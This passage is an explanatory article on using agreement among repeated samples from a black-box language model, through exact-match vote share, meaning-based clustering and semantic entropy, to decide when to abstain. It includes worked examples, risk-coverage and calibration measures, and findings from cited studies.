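# Agreement among sampled answers as a signal for when a black-box language model should abstain

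## Why might disagreement between repeated answers show that a model does not know?

Large language models write fluent answers whether or not they learned the relevant facts in training, and the wording of a single answer rarely shows whether they did. Some systems therefore ask the model the same question several times, compare the answers, and withhold the answer if they disagree. This approach requires neither access to the model's internals nor a reference source to check against. It assumes that invented answers tend to vary from one attempt to the next, while known answers stay the same.

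In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Someone who saw all three dates could tell without looking anything up that at least two were wrong, even though no single date gave any particular reason for doubt.

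A language model's replies to the same prompt differ because the software draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using the probabilities the model assigns to every token that could come next. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. A sample is one complete answer drawn this way for a fixed prompt. Temperature is the decoding setting that controls how much samples vary. A high temperature flattens the distribution behind each draw, so samples vary more, and a low one sharpens it, so they vary less. Users cannot always set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026, entry for October 7), a request that sets it on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error.

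Anyone who could read the probabilities directly would have less need to sample. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) distinguishes grey-box methods, which use token probabilities, from black-box methods, which use only the returned text. A black-box model is therefore one that returns only text, without token probabilities or internal states. A model's status can change when its interface does. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) treated GPT-4 as a black box because it did not expose its output probabilities at the time of writing, but added that it had since begun to. Access can also be reduced. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though the same user still got some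 back from GPT-5.1.

### Answering, abstaining and keeping score

To abstain is to withhold an answer, whether by saying "I don't know", showing nothing, or passing the question to someone else. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, gives several reasons to abstain: a question may have no answer, a reply may conflict with human values, or the model may have too little confidence in its answer. Agreement among samples measures confidence, so it does not help identify harmful requests.

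A model could in principle abstain on its own, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this because they award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well on them ends up guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes two fixes. Developers can train the answering model to choose between responding and abstaining, or they can leave it unchanged and add a separate selector that decides whether to show its answer. Someone who can only query a model may still ask it to abstain when unsure, but the birthday prompt did that and got three wrong dates. A selector is more dependable for an outsider, and it can use repeated samples to make its decision.

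A selector needs a confidence score for each answer and a threshold. It shows the answer if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the definitions for judging the result. Let $g(x)=1$ if the system answers question $x$ and $g(x)=0$ if it abstains, and let $\ell(x)=1$ if the answer is wrong and $0$ if it is right. Then

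$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those. Neither means much alone, because a system that abstains on every question makes no mistakes but is useless. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. One of Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifiers, which sorted small photographs into ten classes, got about 6.5% wrong when it answered every time. With a threshold chosen for a target selective risk of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

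The same bookkeeping applies to sampled answers. Suppose that someone asks a model six questions, ten times each, and takes the most common reply as the answer. The confidence score is the vote share, the fraction of samples that give that reply (many papers call it self-consistency). These results are invented:

| Question | Vote share | Answer correct? | Coverage with the threshold here | Selective risk with the threshold here |
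|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | yes | 17% | 0% |
| B | 0.9 | yes | 33% | 0% |
| C | 0.8 | no | 50% | 33% |
| D | 0.7 | yes | 67% | 25% |
| E | 0.6 | no | 83% | 40% |
| F | 0.5 | no | 100% | 50% |

With a cautious threshold of 0.9, the system answers two of the six questions, both correctly. At 0.7 it answers four and gets one wrong. Selective risk can fall as coverage rises. Here it drops from 33% to 25% from C to D, because the samples agreed more on a mistake than on a correct answer. To compare whole curves, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses the area under them, where lower is better, and also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

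### A good ranking need not give good probabilities

Farquhar and colleagues interpret AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The invented example has three right answers and three wrong ones, which makes nine right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher vote share in eight of them, all except D against C, so vote share separates right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 8/9, or about 0.89.

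The same vote shares are poorly calibrated as probabilities of being correct. If a score is calibrated, 80% of the answers it marks 0.8 are correct, for example. These vote shares average 0.75, but only half of the answers are correct. Questions A to C average 0.9 with two of three correct, and D to F average 0.6 with one of three correct. Subtracting 0.25 from every vote share would make their average match the accuracy, but it would not change the AUROC or the risk-coverage curve. A score of 0.5 for every question would also match the overall accuracy, but it could not be used to rank the questions.

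*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several confidence scores for PaLM, a Google model, on a set of trivia questions. One score was the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Another was based on the number of distinct answers among ten samples, with fewer answers meaning higher confidence. The two had almost the same AUROC, 0.826 for the answer probability and 0.829 for the count, but the count was better calibrated. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over ten bins of questions, was 0.080, compared with 0.205 for the answer probability. This difference hardly mattered for abstaining. If the system had to keep 80% accuracy, it could answer 87.6% of the questions using the answer probability and 88.1% using the count.

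So a selector can work well even when its scores are not reliable probabilities, as long as there is a set of questions with known answers for choosing the threshold. Without such a set, calibration matters much more, because the threshold has to be based on the scores alone.

### Why scattered answers suggest ignorance

The usual argument for ranking answers by agreement starts with the probability distribution that the samples come from. Manakul and colleagues contrast two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentioned Messi many times will give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" very little. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions. The model still samples a continuation, which is likely to be false.

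A model may have to guess when asked about a rare fact. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on false answers for models that have just finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. For arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, the rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should answer at least about 20% of questions about birthdays falsely.

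Two samples match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible answer. Suppose a model "knows" a birthday if its training left most of its probability, say 0.9, on the correct date. Two samples then match at least 81% of the time. If the model does not know, and its probability is spread evenly over 365 dates, they match once in 365 times. A match is therefore nearly 300 times more likely if the model knows the birthday. By Bayes' rule, an observer who began with even odds on whether the model knew should put the chance above 99% after one match.

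That figure depends almost entirely on the ignorant model spreading its guesses across 365 dates. If the model instead splits its probability equally between two dates, its samples match half the time, and a match should raise the observer's confidence that it knows the answer only from 50% to about 62%. If it puts 0.9 on a single wrong date, a match is no evidence that it knows.

The argument therefore assumes that wrong answers scatter. Farquhar and colleagues build this limit into their vocabulary. They reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. Their example is the target of the drug sotorasib, for which a model sometimes gives the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes G12D. They make no claim to catch consistent errors, such as a misconception that the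 model picked up in training and repeats every time. (The sotorasib case also shows that disagreement can mean partial knowledge, so abstaining will sometimes suppress a right answer.)

Answers also scatter less when few are plausible. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but in ten trials the model returned only "2" or "3". On a multiple-choice question with four options, the most common answer's vote share cannot fall below a quarter, even if every pick is random. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) takes this minimum into account when interpreting such scores. A vote share of 0.5 is much less remarkable on a four-option test than on a question about an obscure birthday.

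The argument also assumes that the question has one right answer, as a question about a birthday does. Cole and colleagues give the example "Where does the new fallout game take place?" The answer depends on which game the asker means, so a well-informed model may give different but equally defensible replies.

Even where both assumptions hold, sampling measures only the model's own distribution over answers. As samples accumulate, the share that gives each answer approaches the model's probability for that answer under the decoding settings in use. Counting sampled answers improves in one respect on reading the probability of one exact string. Cole and colleagues point out that the string's probability leaves out every other string that yields the same answer, while the counts include them. But the model's distribution need not track the truth, so *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination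 in Large Language Models* (2026) treats agreement among one model's samples as less independent evidence than agreement with a well-sourced external record.

Ding tested how closely agreement tracks correctness, using 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from three GPT-4.1 models of 2025. The questions covered graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The rank correlation between vote share and the correctness of the majority answer was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). On these tests, higher agreement tended to go with correct answers, as expected, but it left most of the variation in correctness unexplained.

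There are three main ways to define and score agreement among samples. Voting counts identical answers and uses the share of samples that give the most common one. Clustering by meaning groups answers that differ only in wording, then counts the groups or measures how evenly the samples are spread across them. Checking takes one answer, often a longer passage, and tests its statements against the other samples.

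## How does exact-match voting become a rule for abstaining?

Exact-match voting treats two samples as the same answer only if their text is identical after some light cleaning up. Suppose a system asks a model "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" ten times. It gets "St. Louis" three times, "St. Louis, Missouri" twice, "Chicago" twice, and "Saint Louis", "Paris" and "London" once each. To decide whether to show an answer, the system goes through five steps:

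1. Draw $n$ samples for the same prompt.
2. Extract the final answer from each sample and ignore any reasoning before it.
3. Normalise the answers, for example by putting them in lower case and removing punctuation.
4. Count identical answers and pick the most common one.
5. Show that answer if its vote share reaches a cut-off, and otherwise abstain.

If $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the normalised answers, the most common answer $\hat a$ and its vote share $V$ are

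$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i=a], \qquad V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The leading string here is "St. Louis", with $V=0.3$. With a cut-off of 0.5 the system abstains, even though six of the ten samples name the right city.

The rule also needs a way to break ties, chosen in advance. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, pick at random among the tied answers. Tied answers can have at most half the votes each, so the tie-break only matters if the cut-off for answering is 0.5 or lower.

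The rule must also cover samples from which the software cannot extract an answer. Del and colleagues discard them, and drop a question if none of its samples is usable (under 1% of their questions). A deployed system cannot drop a question, so it would have to abstain when no sample is usable. Discarding samples also inflates agreement. If four of ten samples are unreadable and four of the other six agree, the vote share is 0.67 without the unreadable samples and 0.4 with them. Keeping all ten in the denominator is more cautious, but the system will then sometimes abstain just because the model got the format wrong.

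### Voting began as a way to raise accuracy

The first four steps come from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues wanted more correct answers and did not build a system that abstains. They prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering. The usual method then was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives one fixed answer. Wang and colleagues instead drew 40 samples, took the text after "The answer is" in each, and chose the majority answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

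In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a 60-mile bike trip has one stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The model's greedy answer for the distance between the stops was 40 miles, because it did not subtract the last 15. Two sampled solutions reached the correct 25 miles by different reasoning. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning converge on one answer more often than mistaken ones do.

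They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that sample, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, this gave 74.1% accuracy, about the same as the plain count, which doesn't require access to token probabilities.

The link to abstaining comes from a side observation by Wang and colleagues. On GSM8K, the share of samples that agreed with the majority answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

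Later work found the same pattern on factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, 4,326 short questions that OpenAI collected to be hard for its GPT-4 models. They asked OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by string match. For every model, accuracy rose with the top answer's vote share. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so its vote share could almost have served as the probability that the answer was correct. The smaller models were less well calibrated.

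Vote share is still useful, but well short of perfect, for newer models that reason at length before answering. Del and colleagues tested three open models on 17 tasks. With eight samples per question, vote share had an average AUROC of 0.794 in mathematics, 0.755 in other scientific and technical subjects, and 0.713 in the humanities.

### Three scores from the same samples

Vote share is one of several scores that exact matching makes possible. Another is the share of samples that match a separate answer generated at low temperature. A third is the number of distinct strings. Cole and colleagues tested the last two on PaLM, sampling at temperature 0.5, putting the answers in lower case and removing punctuation. Their "repetition" score is the share of samples identical to the greedy answer, and their "diversity" score is

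$$1-\frac{\text{number of distinct answers}}{\text{number of samples}}.$$

Despite its name, the diversity score is higher when the answers are less diverse. Papers also differ in what they mean by "repetition". *Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (2024) uses it for the vote share.

Vote share and the greedy match can differ a lot. If eight of ten sampled answers for the bike trip were 25 miles and the greedy answer was 40, the vote share would be 0.8 and the greedy match at most 0.2. The vote share measures support for the most common answer, and the greedy match measures support for the greedy answer, so a system should not use the vote share to decide whether to show the greedy answer. The greedy match also needs an extra query at temperature 0, which not every interface permits.

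Counting distinct strings ignores how many votes each one gets. Ten samples that split 7–1–1–1 and ten that split 3–3–2–2 both contain four distinct strings, but the largest vote share is 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

Cole and colleagues measured how many questions the system could answer while keeping 80% accuracy. They used only the unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. AmbigQA contains questions from the same source that raters judged ambiguous. Flan-PaLM is PaLM trained further to follow instructions.

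| Model and questions | Answer probability | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, Natural Questions | 44.2% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| PaLM, AmbigQA | 17.4% | 16.1% | 26.2% |
| Flan-PaLM, Natural Questions | 70.7% | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| Flan-PaLM, AmbigQA | 27.3% | 28.1% | 52.9% |

On clear questions the choice of score made little difference. On ambiguous ones repetition did much better, perhaps because it counts how many samples match the greedy answer. These figures count an answer as correct if it fits any reasonable reading of the question. Under a stricter rule that required the answer to fit the reading the model had chosen, repetition still beat diversity for PaLM on AmbigQA, 20.6% to 13.0%. Cole and colleagues did not test vote share, so their results apply to it only to the extent that the greedy answer is also the most common one.

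### How much tidying the strings need

All three scores depend on normalisation. Cole and colleagues' clean-up would not help with the Olympic question, because "st louis", "saint louis" and "st louis missouri" are still three different strings. A rule that expands "St." to "Saint" merges two of them:

| Score for the ten Olympic answers | Raw strings | After expanding "St." |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.3 | 0.4 |
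| Share matching a greedy answer of "St. Louis" | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Share matching a greedy answer of "St. Louis, Missouri" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Number of distinct strings | 6 | 5 |
| Diversity score | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The model's answers are the same in both columns, but with a cut-off of 0.4, the system would abstain under one rule and answer correctly under the other.

Also deleting everything after a comma would bring the vote share to 0.6, but it would count "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" as the same answer, creating false agreement. With too little normalisation, however, the system abstains on questions where the model's answers agree in meaning. Safe rules are easier to find for numbers. For example, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, treat 26 and 26.00 as the same answer.

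Careful wording can do some of this work before sampling starts. The writers of SimpleQA had to ask "which city" or "which company" rather than "where", because "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with either Chicago or the law firm Sidley & Austin. They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" rather than "when". This helps, but it does not fix the spelling. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" do not match as strings. Wei and colleagues' vote shares may therefore understate how often the models agreed with themselves. (The alternative is to give up on strings and group the answers by meaning, which the next section covers.)

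### Why a vote share of 0.5 can mean very different things

On a four-option question, the most common answer must get at least a quarter of the votes, which means at least three out of ten, and chance usually gives it more. If a model picked uniformly at random every time, the vote share would still reach 0.5 on about 31% of questions, so a cut-off of 0.5 would let those guesses through. Models can also prefer an option for its position in the list, which raises agreement further.

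Integer and free-text answers have no such floor. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are integers from 0 to 999. Ten random picks from that range would all differ about 96% of the time, giving the lowest possible vote share of $1/n$, or 0.1 with ten samples. Five of the ten would almost never match. A cut-off chosen on multiple-choice questions should not be used for open-ended ones, or vice versa.

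Del and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. With eight samples, vote share had an AUROC of 0.900 on AIME and 0.776 on multiple-choice mathematics, as one would expect if wrong integers scatter more than wrong multiple-choice answers. But the AUROC was only 0.707 on GSM8K, which also has numerical answers. The AIME result is also imprecise because it comes from only 60 problems.

### Using entropy or the runner-up

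Vote share takes no account of how the losing votes are distributed. Arana and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 meeting, use the entropy of the extracted answers instead:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$. Entropy is 0 if all samples agree and grows as the votes spread out. The system answers if $H$ is at or below a threshold and abstains if it is above.

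One study drew five samples per prompt at temperature 0.7 from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 130 prompts were 50 GSM8K problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. Across the 520 prompt-model pairs, all five answers agreed in 421 cases, and they were wrong in 40 of these (9.5%). In the other 99, the majority answer was wrong 61 times (61.6%). Abstaining on any disagreement would have cut selective risk, the error rate among answered prompts, from 19.4% to 9.5% at 81% coverage.

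Arana and colleagues report that coverage and accuracy stayed the same for every threshold up to 0.5, and conclude that the threshold needs no careful tuning. The plateau results from using five samples. The smallest possible disagreement is a 4–1 split, which already has an entropy of 0.50, so all of those thresholds give the same rule of answering only if the samples are unanimous. With five samples, entropy ranks splits in the same order as vote share, except that it separates some ties, such as 3–2 and 3–1–1. With more samples, the two scores can rank splits differently. For example, a 5–5 split has a lower entropy than a 6–1–1–1–1 split, but also a lower vote share.

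The headline error rates also depend partly on the choice of tasks. For the constraint prompts, Arana and colleagues used whether the output satisfied the constraint as the extracted "answer", and they graded the output by the same test. A system that can check this automatically can reject a bad output without voting. These prompts accounted for 30 of the 101 errors, and entropy had an AUROC of 0.963 on them. Its AUROC was only 0.680 on the maths problems and 0.656 on the multiple-choice questions, and these results are a better guide to how the method would perform on other tasks. The comparison with semantic entropy, a method that groups answers by meaning, is uninformative too, because the version they tested also used exact matching.

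A rule can also use the top answer's lead over the runner-up. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (2025) includes this gap among its confidence scores, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) base an abstention rule on it in *BARS*. The version they ran on a language model accepts an answer only if the observed gap, minus two standard errors, clears a threshold. Once "St." is expanded, the Olympic answers have a gap of $0.4-0.2=0.2$, and two standard errors are about 0.47. The system would not accept "Saint Louis", because ten samples are too few to show that it is even the model's most likely string.

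With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, this rule declined 18.8% of GSM8K questions. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it declined about half and got 82.5% of the rest right. Liu and colleagues prove error bounds only for a stricter version of the rule, which needs more samples than they had in these tests. The bounds cover only whether the system has found the model's most probable answer, which may itself be wrong.

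## How are answers grouped by meaning and turned into an entropy?

Exact matching fails when a model answers in sentences. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, which sector of construction refineries and power plants belong to. Three samples all named the industrial sector, but each used a different sentence, so exact matching counts them as three answers. If ten samples are all worded differently, each has a vote share of 0.1, whether they all mean the same thing or give ten different answers.

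Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary in *Semantic Uncertainty*. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, but only 0.33 if the first two count as one. If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris", no answers can be merged and the entropy stays at 0.94, which means that entropy computed over exact strings is the same in both cases.

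### Sorting samples into clusters

Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. They tested this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that reads two texts and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Theirs was DeBERTa-large, which is much smaller than the models that produce the answers. The procedure has six steps:

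1. Draw $n$ samples for the same question.
2. Put the first sample in a cluster of its own.
3. Take the next sample and pair it with the first member of an existing cluster, attaching the question to both.
4. Run the NLI model in both directions. If it returns "entailment" both times, add the sample to that cluster.
5. Otherwise try the next cluster, and open a new one if none matches.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every sample has a cluster.

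The entailment test has to include the question because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

The test checks entailment in both directions because a vague answer follows from many specific ones. "In the 1990s" follows from "1994" and from "1998", so a one-way test could put all three in the same cluster. But the two-way test can also separate compatible answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, for which the reference answer was 1998. Two samples gave 1 October 1998 and one gave just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method separated them and treated the model as uncertain.

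Here is the procedure applied to the ten answers about the 1904 Olympics, in one possible order, with a judge that accepts all three ways of writing St. Louis:

| Sample | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | – | opens cluster A |
| St. Louis | A | joins A |
| Chicago | A | opens cluster B |
| St. Louis, Missouri | A | joins A |
| Paris | A, B | opens cluster C |
| Saint Louis | A | joins A |
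| Chicago | A, B | joins B |
| London | A, B, C | opens cluster D |
| St. Louis | A | joins A |
| St. Louis, Missouri | A | joins A |

The clusters contain 6, 2, 1 and 1 samples. The vote share of the top answer is now 0.6, up from 0.3 with raw strings, so a system with a cut-off of 0.5 now names the right city instead of abstaining. Sorting took 13 comparisons, each with two runs of the NLI model, whereas comparing every pair would have taken 45 comparisons.

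Checking only one member of each cluster is safe if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) notes that real judges' decisions are not guaranteed to be transitive. Suppose a judge matches "St. Louis" with "St. Louis, Missouri", and "St. Louis, Missouri" with "St. Louis, Missouri, during the World's Fair", but does not match the shortest answer with the longest. If "St. Louis" comes first, the longest answer starts a second cluster. If "St. Louis, Missouri" comes first, all three end up together. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged that the order could affect the clusters but noticed no problem when they inspected the outputs.

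*VISTA* (2026), which audits models that answer questions about images, compares every pair of answers and puts any that are connected by a chain of matches into one cluster. The order then makes no difference, but the system always makes all 45 comparisons, and one false match can merge two large clusters. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses the original rule, with the same kind of NLI model.

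### From clusters to an entropy

If the interface returns token probabilities, the software can multiply them to get the probability $p(s\mid x)$ of a whole answer $s$ to question $x$. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over all the ways of wording it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the meanings:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x).$$

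Nobody can list every wording of every possible answer, so the sums include only the sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.

For black-box models, they proposed discrete semantic entropy, which uses each cluster's share of the samples instead. If cluster $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ samples and there are $K$ clusters, then

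$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\ln\frac{n_k}{n}.$$

For the Olympic question this gives

$$H=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 1.09.$$

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It would have been 1.70 nats for the six raw strings. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy makes these figures easier to read. $e^{1.09}$ is about 3, so the answers are about as spread out as three equally common ones. The equivalent for the raw strings is about 5.5.

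As with exact matching, the system compares $H$ with a threshold, but entropy does not determine which answer to show. Farquhar and colleagues treated a separate answer, drawn at temperature 0.1, as the model's answer. In the Olympic example, the entropy would be 1.09 even if that separate answer were "Chicago". A system should therefore show an answer from the largest cluster, or at least check that the separate answer belongs to it.

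Refusals need a separate rule because ten replies of "I don't know" form a single cluster with an entropy of 0, the same as ten identical dates. In experiments with biographies, GPT-4 often refused to answer, so Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

### What counting samples gives up

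Suppose the interface had returned the probability of each Olympic answer: 0.35 for "St. Louis", 0.15 for "St. Louis, Missouri", 0.10 for "Saint Louis", 0.12 for "Chicago", 0.08 for "Paris" and 0.04 for "London". These numbers are invented.

| Meaning | Share of samples | Total probability of the sampled wordings | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Chicago | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
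| Paris | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| London | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Entropy in nats | 1.09 | | 0.89 |

The model is twice as likely to answer "Paris" as "London", but each came up once, so counting gives them equal weight. The counts also leave out the remaining 0.16 of probability, which belongs to answers that never came up. Rescaling the probabilities also loses this information, which the unscaled total of 0.84 shows. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which classifies methods of this kind, cites evidence that black-box approximations underestimate semantic entropy.

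Entropy computed from counts is also coarse. Ten samples allow only 42 combinations of cluster sizes, so discrete semantic entropy can take at most 42 values, and many questions will have the same score. A small change in the threshold can therefore change the decision for many questions.

Even when token probabilities are available, long answers get lower probabilities than short ones because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Researchers therefore often average the log-probability over the tokens, but the results are no longer proper probabilities. Three wordings of one answer, each with a typical token probability of 0.8, add up to 2.4, so Farquhar and colleagues rescale. They also say that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) chose the discrete form for open models whose internals they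 could read, and noted that it avoids the problem of differing answer lengths.

Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 formula takes the unweighted mean of $-\log p$ over the clusters, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. For "Paris" at 0.9 and "London" at 0.1, this gives 1.20, while the true entropy is 0.33. In a blog post about the later paper, Farquhar and colleagues report that weighting each term by its probability gave much better results. The discrete form already uses this weighting.

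The loss from omitting the probabilities seems small. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete form performed about as well as the full one. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) drew 20 samples per question from six small open models, three of which answer questions about images. Across 18 model-dataset pairs, the mean AUROC was 0.612 for the discrete form and 0.610 for the full form. Replacing the NLI model with a judge trained for the task had a much larger effect, raising the means to 0.724 and 0.726.

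This is not very surprising, because a cluster's share of the samples already estimates its probability. Knowing the exact probabilities only removes some of the noise in that estimate.

### Three scores that rank questions differently

The same clusters also give two simpler scores. One is the vote share, which now counts every sample in the largest cluster. The other is the number of meanings, $K$, which *Generating with Confidence* calls NumSet. The Olympic answers have four meanings, a vote share of 0.6 and an entropy of 1.09. Here they are beside three invented questions:

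| Split of ten samples | Number of meanings | Vote share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 8–1–1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 7–1–1–1 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 6–2–1–1 (Olympics) | 4 | 0.6 | 1.09 |

Vote share, entropy and number of meanings can rank the same questions differently. Suppose a model is asked for the years of two treaties, ten times each. For the first treaty, it answers 1912 six times and 1913 four times. For the second, it answers 1850 seven times and three other years once each. A system that may answer only one of the questions would choose the second by vote share (0.7 against 0.6), but the first by entropy (0.67 against 0.94) or by number of meanings (2 against 4). Entropy and number of meanings can also produce different rankings, because an 8–1–1 split has lower entropy than a 6–4 split but more meanings.

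If the model's probabilities matched its chances of being right, vote share would be the score to use. The leading answer would be right 60% of the time for the first treaty and 70% for the second, however the other votes were split. Entropy could do better only if scattered losing answers are a sign of guessing even when the leader's vote share is the same. That is possible, but it would have to be tested on questions with known answers.

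Like the count of distinct strings, the number of meanings ignores how the samples are split, and it never falls as the system draws more samples. But it still carries information about whether the model is right. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from OPT, an open 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, the samples had 3.89 meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27.

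| Dataset | AUROC, number of meanings | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The count probably did worse on CoQA because the sampled answers to most questions there had only one or two distinct meanings, so many questions tied. The entropy in this comparison used token probabilities, so part of its advantage may have come from them and might not carry over to a black-box model. The figures also date from 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues say in their blog post that token-handling bugs made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

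A larger comparison gives no reason to expect one score to work best everywhere. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three older open models. When they kept the model the same and changed the task, the scores ranked very differently, with a mean rank correlation between 0.09 and 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order. When only the text is available, they suggest trying scores based on how often the samples contradict one another, at least for questions with short answers. They also advise testing any score on the intended task.

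*Generating with Confidence* similarly argues for graded scores, because the judge's verdicts may not sort the answers into clean groups. It replaces the yes-or-no links between answers with degrees of similarity and uses these to calculate a fractional count of meanings. If every link is either 0 or 1, a closely related calculation gives the ordinary number of meanings.

### Why entropy thresholds do not transfer

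The value of an entropy depends on the base of its logarithm. The Olympic answers have an entropy of 1.09 with natural logarithms, 1.57 with base 2 and 0.47 with base 10. A system with a threshold of 1.2 would therefore answer if it used natural logarithms but abstain if it used base 2. Researchers use different bases and do not always state which. Farquhar and colleagues write "ln" when they define ordinary entropy and "log" when they define semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues also write "log", but the figures in their Paris example show that they used natural logarithms.

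Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the AUROC or the risk-coverage curve. It does change the threshold, so copying one from another paper or software package is unsafe unless the bases match. The number of samples also matters because it sets the largest possible entropy, which is 2.30 nats for ten samples and 1.39 for four. A threshold of 1.5 nats might work with ten samples, but with four the system would never abstain.

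### The 2024 results

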